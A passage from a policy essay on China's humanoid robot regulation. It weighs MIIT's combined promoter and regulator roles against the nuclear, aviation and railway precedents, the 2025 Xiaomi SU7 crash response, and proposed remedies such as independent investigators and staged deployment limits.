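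Companies and regions also want influence for themselves. The Jianghuai Advanced Technology Center in Anhui province helped write all six of the first national standards, and Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) openly describes the aim of gaining a say over standards in new fields. A company whose robot already meets a proposed limit has good reason to support it, especially if its competitors' robots don't. Members who buy, insure or work beside robots would make it harder to set limits that favour particular companies, and would bring knowledge that the manufacturers lack.

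Speed is another argument for giving one ministry both jobs. An official who sees robots fail in a pilot can change the draft standard without first persuading another agency that the problem exists. Splitting the work also doesn't guarantee independent scrutiny. SESEC expects MIIT's new committee to compete with an existing national committee on AI standards, and that competition may produce overlapping rules rather than stricter ones.

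Officials who promote an industry sometimes warn about it. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's planning commission, said the humanoid industry had to balance its speed of growth against the risk of a bubble. But a bubble threatens the industrial plan itself. A warning that robots injure people would be stronger evidence of an official's independence, because it would protect the public while hurting the plan.

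### Sandboxes, triggers and a car crash

Both regulatory methods named in the Five-Year Plan depend on officials learning from products in use. Angela Huyue Zhang explains in DigiChina that with trigger-based regulation, the state often waits to intervene until problems are visible, systematic and politically important. She credits a similar tolerance with helping China's internet companies grow, but concedes that the sudden change to intervention can frighten investors, as it did in the crackdown on technology companies.

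With a sandbox, the state acts first. A driverless car can't legally use a public road until the traffic rules change, so officials open a limited zone, authorise trials and work out the liability and insurance rules as they go. Zhang argues that China can do this quickly because its hierarchical government can align legislators, ministries and cities.

China has used both methods on cars. For "level 3" systems, which let the driver look away from the road under certain conditions, MIIT and three other ministries opened a sandbox in November 2023. MIIT approved the first two models in December 2025, one for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and the other for certain Beijing expressways at up to 80 km/h. MIIT gave carmakers far more freedom with "level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver watches. It let them sell these systems nationwide without a mandatory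 safety standard, on the assumption that the driver would step in.

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, and the three students in the car died. By Xiaomi's account, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it came to roadworks. The system warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning.

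The authorities then took the following steps:

| Date | Time since the crash | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | 18 days | MIIT tells carmakers to stop exaggerated advertising and to stop testing unfinished functions on customers |
| 17 September 2025 | 172 days | MIIT publishes a draft mandatory standard, which includes checks on whether the driver is paying attention |
| 19 September 2025 | 174 days | The market regulator announces a recall of 116,887 SU7s, which Xiaomi is to repair by a remote update |
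| 2027 | At least 21 months | Planned start of the mandatory standard |

MIIT acted quickly on advertising and updates, partly because it and the market regulator had tightened their rules on remote updates a month before the crash. The authorities needed almost six months to get the affected cars repaired, and a binding performance standard will take far longer. A ministry that promotes an industry can evidently also restrain it, at least after three nationally publicised deaths, but the case is weaker evidence that such a ministry will act on a warning before anyone dies.

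The same delays would matter more for humanoids. At the 10,000 a month that MIIT's forecast implies for the second half of 2026, manufacturers would build another 6,000 in 18 days, 58,000 in 174 days and 210,000 in 21 months. Many would be small machines that can do little damage, and a remote update could fix some of the others. But officials may not notice the accident that would prompt them to act, because a robot knocking over an old woman at home may go unreported, unlike a car crash on an expressway, which brings the police.

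### Why an official might discount a warning

Suppose an official receives a warning that a robot is dangerous. Halting its deployment is worthwhile if

p × H > D,

where p is the probability that the warning is correct, H the harm if it is, and D the cost of the delay. If H is 20 million yuan and D is 1 million, the official should halt the deployment whenever p is above 5 percent. Now suppose that superiors hold the official responsible for the whole delay but only a quarter of the harm, because the accident may happen in another province or after the official's next promotion. The official will then wait until p exceeds 20 percent and ignore a warning that has a 10 percent chance of being right.

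A pure safety regulator has the opposite incentive. If the public blames it for all of the harm but only a fifth of the losses from delay, it will halt the robot at a probability of 1 percent. Some useful robots, including ones that could have taken over dangerous work, will then come late or not at all. Separating promotion from regulation makes sense where ignored warnings do more harm than unnecessary delays, which is more likely for a robot that lifts patients than for one that sorts parcels.

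### What happened to nuclear power and aviation

In 1954, Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to license the reactors. The division that developed reactors also controlled much of the safety research. In 1970 and 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheated reactor core. At long public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own specialists said they doubted its cooling rules were strict enough. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency.

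This history shows how promotion can weaken safety without anyone lying, because the developers decide which safety questions get money. It also shows that separating promotion from regulation has limits. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators recovered in time. The operators of Three Mile Island never learned the lesson, and the same kind of failure led to a partial meltdown there in 1979. A presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new agency.

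The new agency has since faced the opposite criticism. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

Separating promotion from regulation would be harder for AI than it was for nuclear power. The nuclear regulator had to supervise a few dozen reactors and could spend years on each, whereas a robot maker can change thousands of machines overnight. The government also had its own nuclear laboratories, because it had developed the technology. Most expertise in frontier AI is in private companies, so a new agency would have to hire from them or rely on what they told it.

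After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, critics accused the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of protecting the airlines it supervised. That October, Congress removed the duty to "promote" aviation from the FAA's mandate and made safety its highest priority, but left the agency intact. The legislators who negotiated the final text explained that they wanted to address the public's perception of a conflict and did not intend to change how the FAA worked.

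Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification on its behalf. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. A new mandate evidently doesn't make a regulator independent if the manufacturer still does the checking. This warning applies more directly to humanoids than the nuclear case does, because Chinese robot makers help write the standards and users may write the tests in the deployment campaign.

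The comparison with aviation also has limits. An aircraft has a fixed purpose and trained pilots, while a humanoid may do dozens of tasks for untrained users. Nobody can hide a crash that kills a hundred people, but a frontier model can do damage, for instance by helping a criminal break into a computer, without anyone learning which model was involved.

Separating these roles is possible in China's political system, because the government has already done it for the railways. The Ministry of Railways both ran the trains and supervised their safety until 2013, when the government split it into a company and a regulator. One reason for the reform was a 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou that killed 40 people. Corruption and debt were others.

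### Is slow governance the biggest risk?

Shaoshan Liu, who heads embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, thinks the main danger is government delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides this delay into the time governments take to see where robots are in use and how they affect people's work, the time they then take to respond, and the time they take to get help to the people who lose out. Liu counts only a response with consequences, such as a new enforceable duty, a formal review or money paid out, so a ministry's public statement or preliminary consultation does not end the delay.

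Liu calls this the biggest risk because a government can't do much about the others, such as job losses, accidents or a growing monopoly, if it can't see them. He expects embodied AI to be harder to track than earlier machines because an improved model can spread to many kinds of robots at once. A warehouse robot may also take over the carrying while workers keep the packing, leaving employment statistics unchanged.

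Liu's evidence is thinner than the title suggests. The deployment figures come from conventional industrial robots, of which China installed 295,045 in 2024, or 54 percent of the world total. He concedes that there is little data on robots with general models and that these robots have not yet spread through the economy. He offers his historical examples, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, only as illustrations. Most of his argument concerns work and market power, so he says little about physical safety, such as the risk of a humanoid falling on someone. The claim that delay makes other harms worse is convincing, but nobody has shown that delay is a greater risk than, say, unreliable robots.

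The best reply to Liu is that state-run pilots shorten the first delay. MIIT's deployment campaign includes more than 300 workplaces, and the ministry will receive test results from them. IT之家 reported that by May 2026 more than 100 companies had registered over 28,000 humanoids on the identity platform. That is probably more than half of those built since the start of 2025. Few other governments know as much about where their robots are, and in November MIIT proposed extending identity codes to every type of robot.

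An identity code doesn't record what the robot did. Liu would require large users to report the software version, tasks, operating hours and staff changes. In his warehouse example, the operator would also report safety incidents, and a review would begin if robot hours rose by more than 20 percent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 percent. The operator would cross both limits if robot hours went from 1,000 to 1,250 a week and workers' hours from 4,000 to 3,500. Liu stresses that the figures are illustrative. Such a trigger could start a review without waiting for a scandal like the one that set off the reaction to the Xiaomi crash.

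Liu looks for remedies within the existing system rather than asking for MIIT to be split. One reason may be that his institute has a seat on MIIT's standards committee, though this doesn't invalidate his argument.

### Remedies short of breaking up a ministry

An independent accident investigator is probably the best first step. Congress made the US National Transportation Safety Board independent of the Transportation Department in 1974. The board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, but it can't write rules or fine anyone. The FAA may reject its recommendations but has to respond to them. Because the board neither approves aircraft nor promotes airlines, it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. In China, the Ministry of Emergency Management could do this for robots in workplaces, while homes and care homes would need a separate arrangement. An investigator would need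 access to the robot's logs and the freedom to publish findings that embarrassed MIIT.

Investigations come after the damage, so regulators also need reports of minor faults. American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes the names, because pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Robot operators may be just as reluctant to report theirs to a ministry that ranks them by their success. Published figures would also have to include operating hours, because a robot that causes five injuries in 100,000 hours is ten times as dangerous as one that causes five in a million.

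China could easily set safety targets alongside its output targets, because its officials are used to working with numerical targets. MIIT's proposed target of 100 standards by 2028 measures only how many documents the committees finish, though the ministry also wants more than 200 companies to apply them, as Xinhua reports. A target for fewer accidents would be worse, because the simplest way to meet it is to leave accidents unreported. Officials could instead measure the share of incidents that an outside body has investigated within 30 days, or the share of robots that their makers can return to an earlier software version within a day.

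Staged limits on deployment would do the most to prevent harm, because makers could deploy more robots only as they gathered evidence of safety. A maker could start with 100 robots, enough to complete the 30,000-hour test for dangerous failures in 30 days. It could then deploy 1,000 robots, which would complete 300,000 hours in the next 30 days and could demonstrate a failure rate ten times lower. After a dangerous failure, the maker could not add robots until it had found the cause.

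It is hard to decide who should lift the limit. If MIIT does it while provinces are waiting to report their deployment figures, its roles as promoter and regulator will conflict again at every stage. An outside laboratory could certify the hours and the failures, and MIIT could still make the decision but publish its reasons whenever it went against the laboratory's advice.
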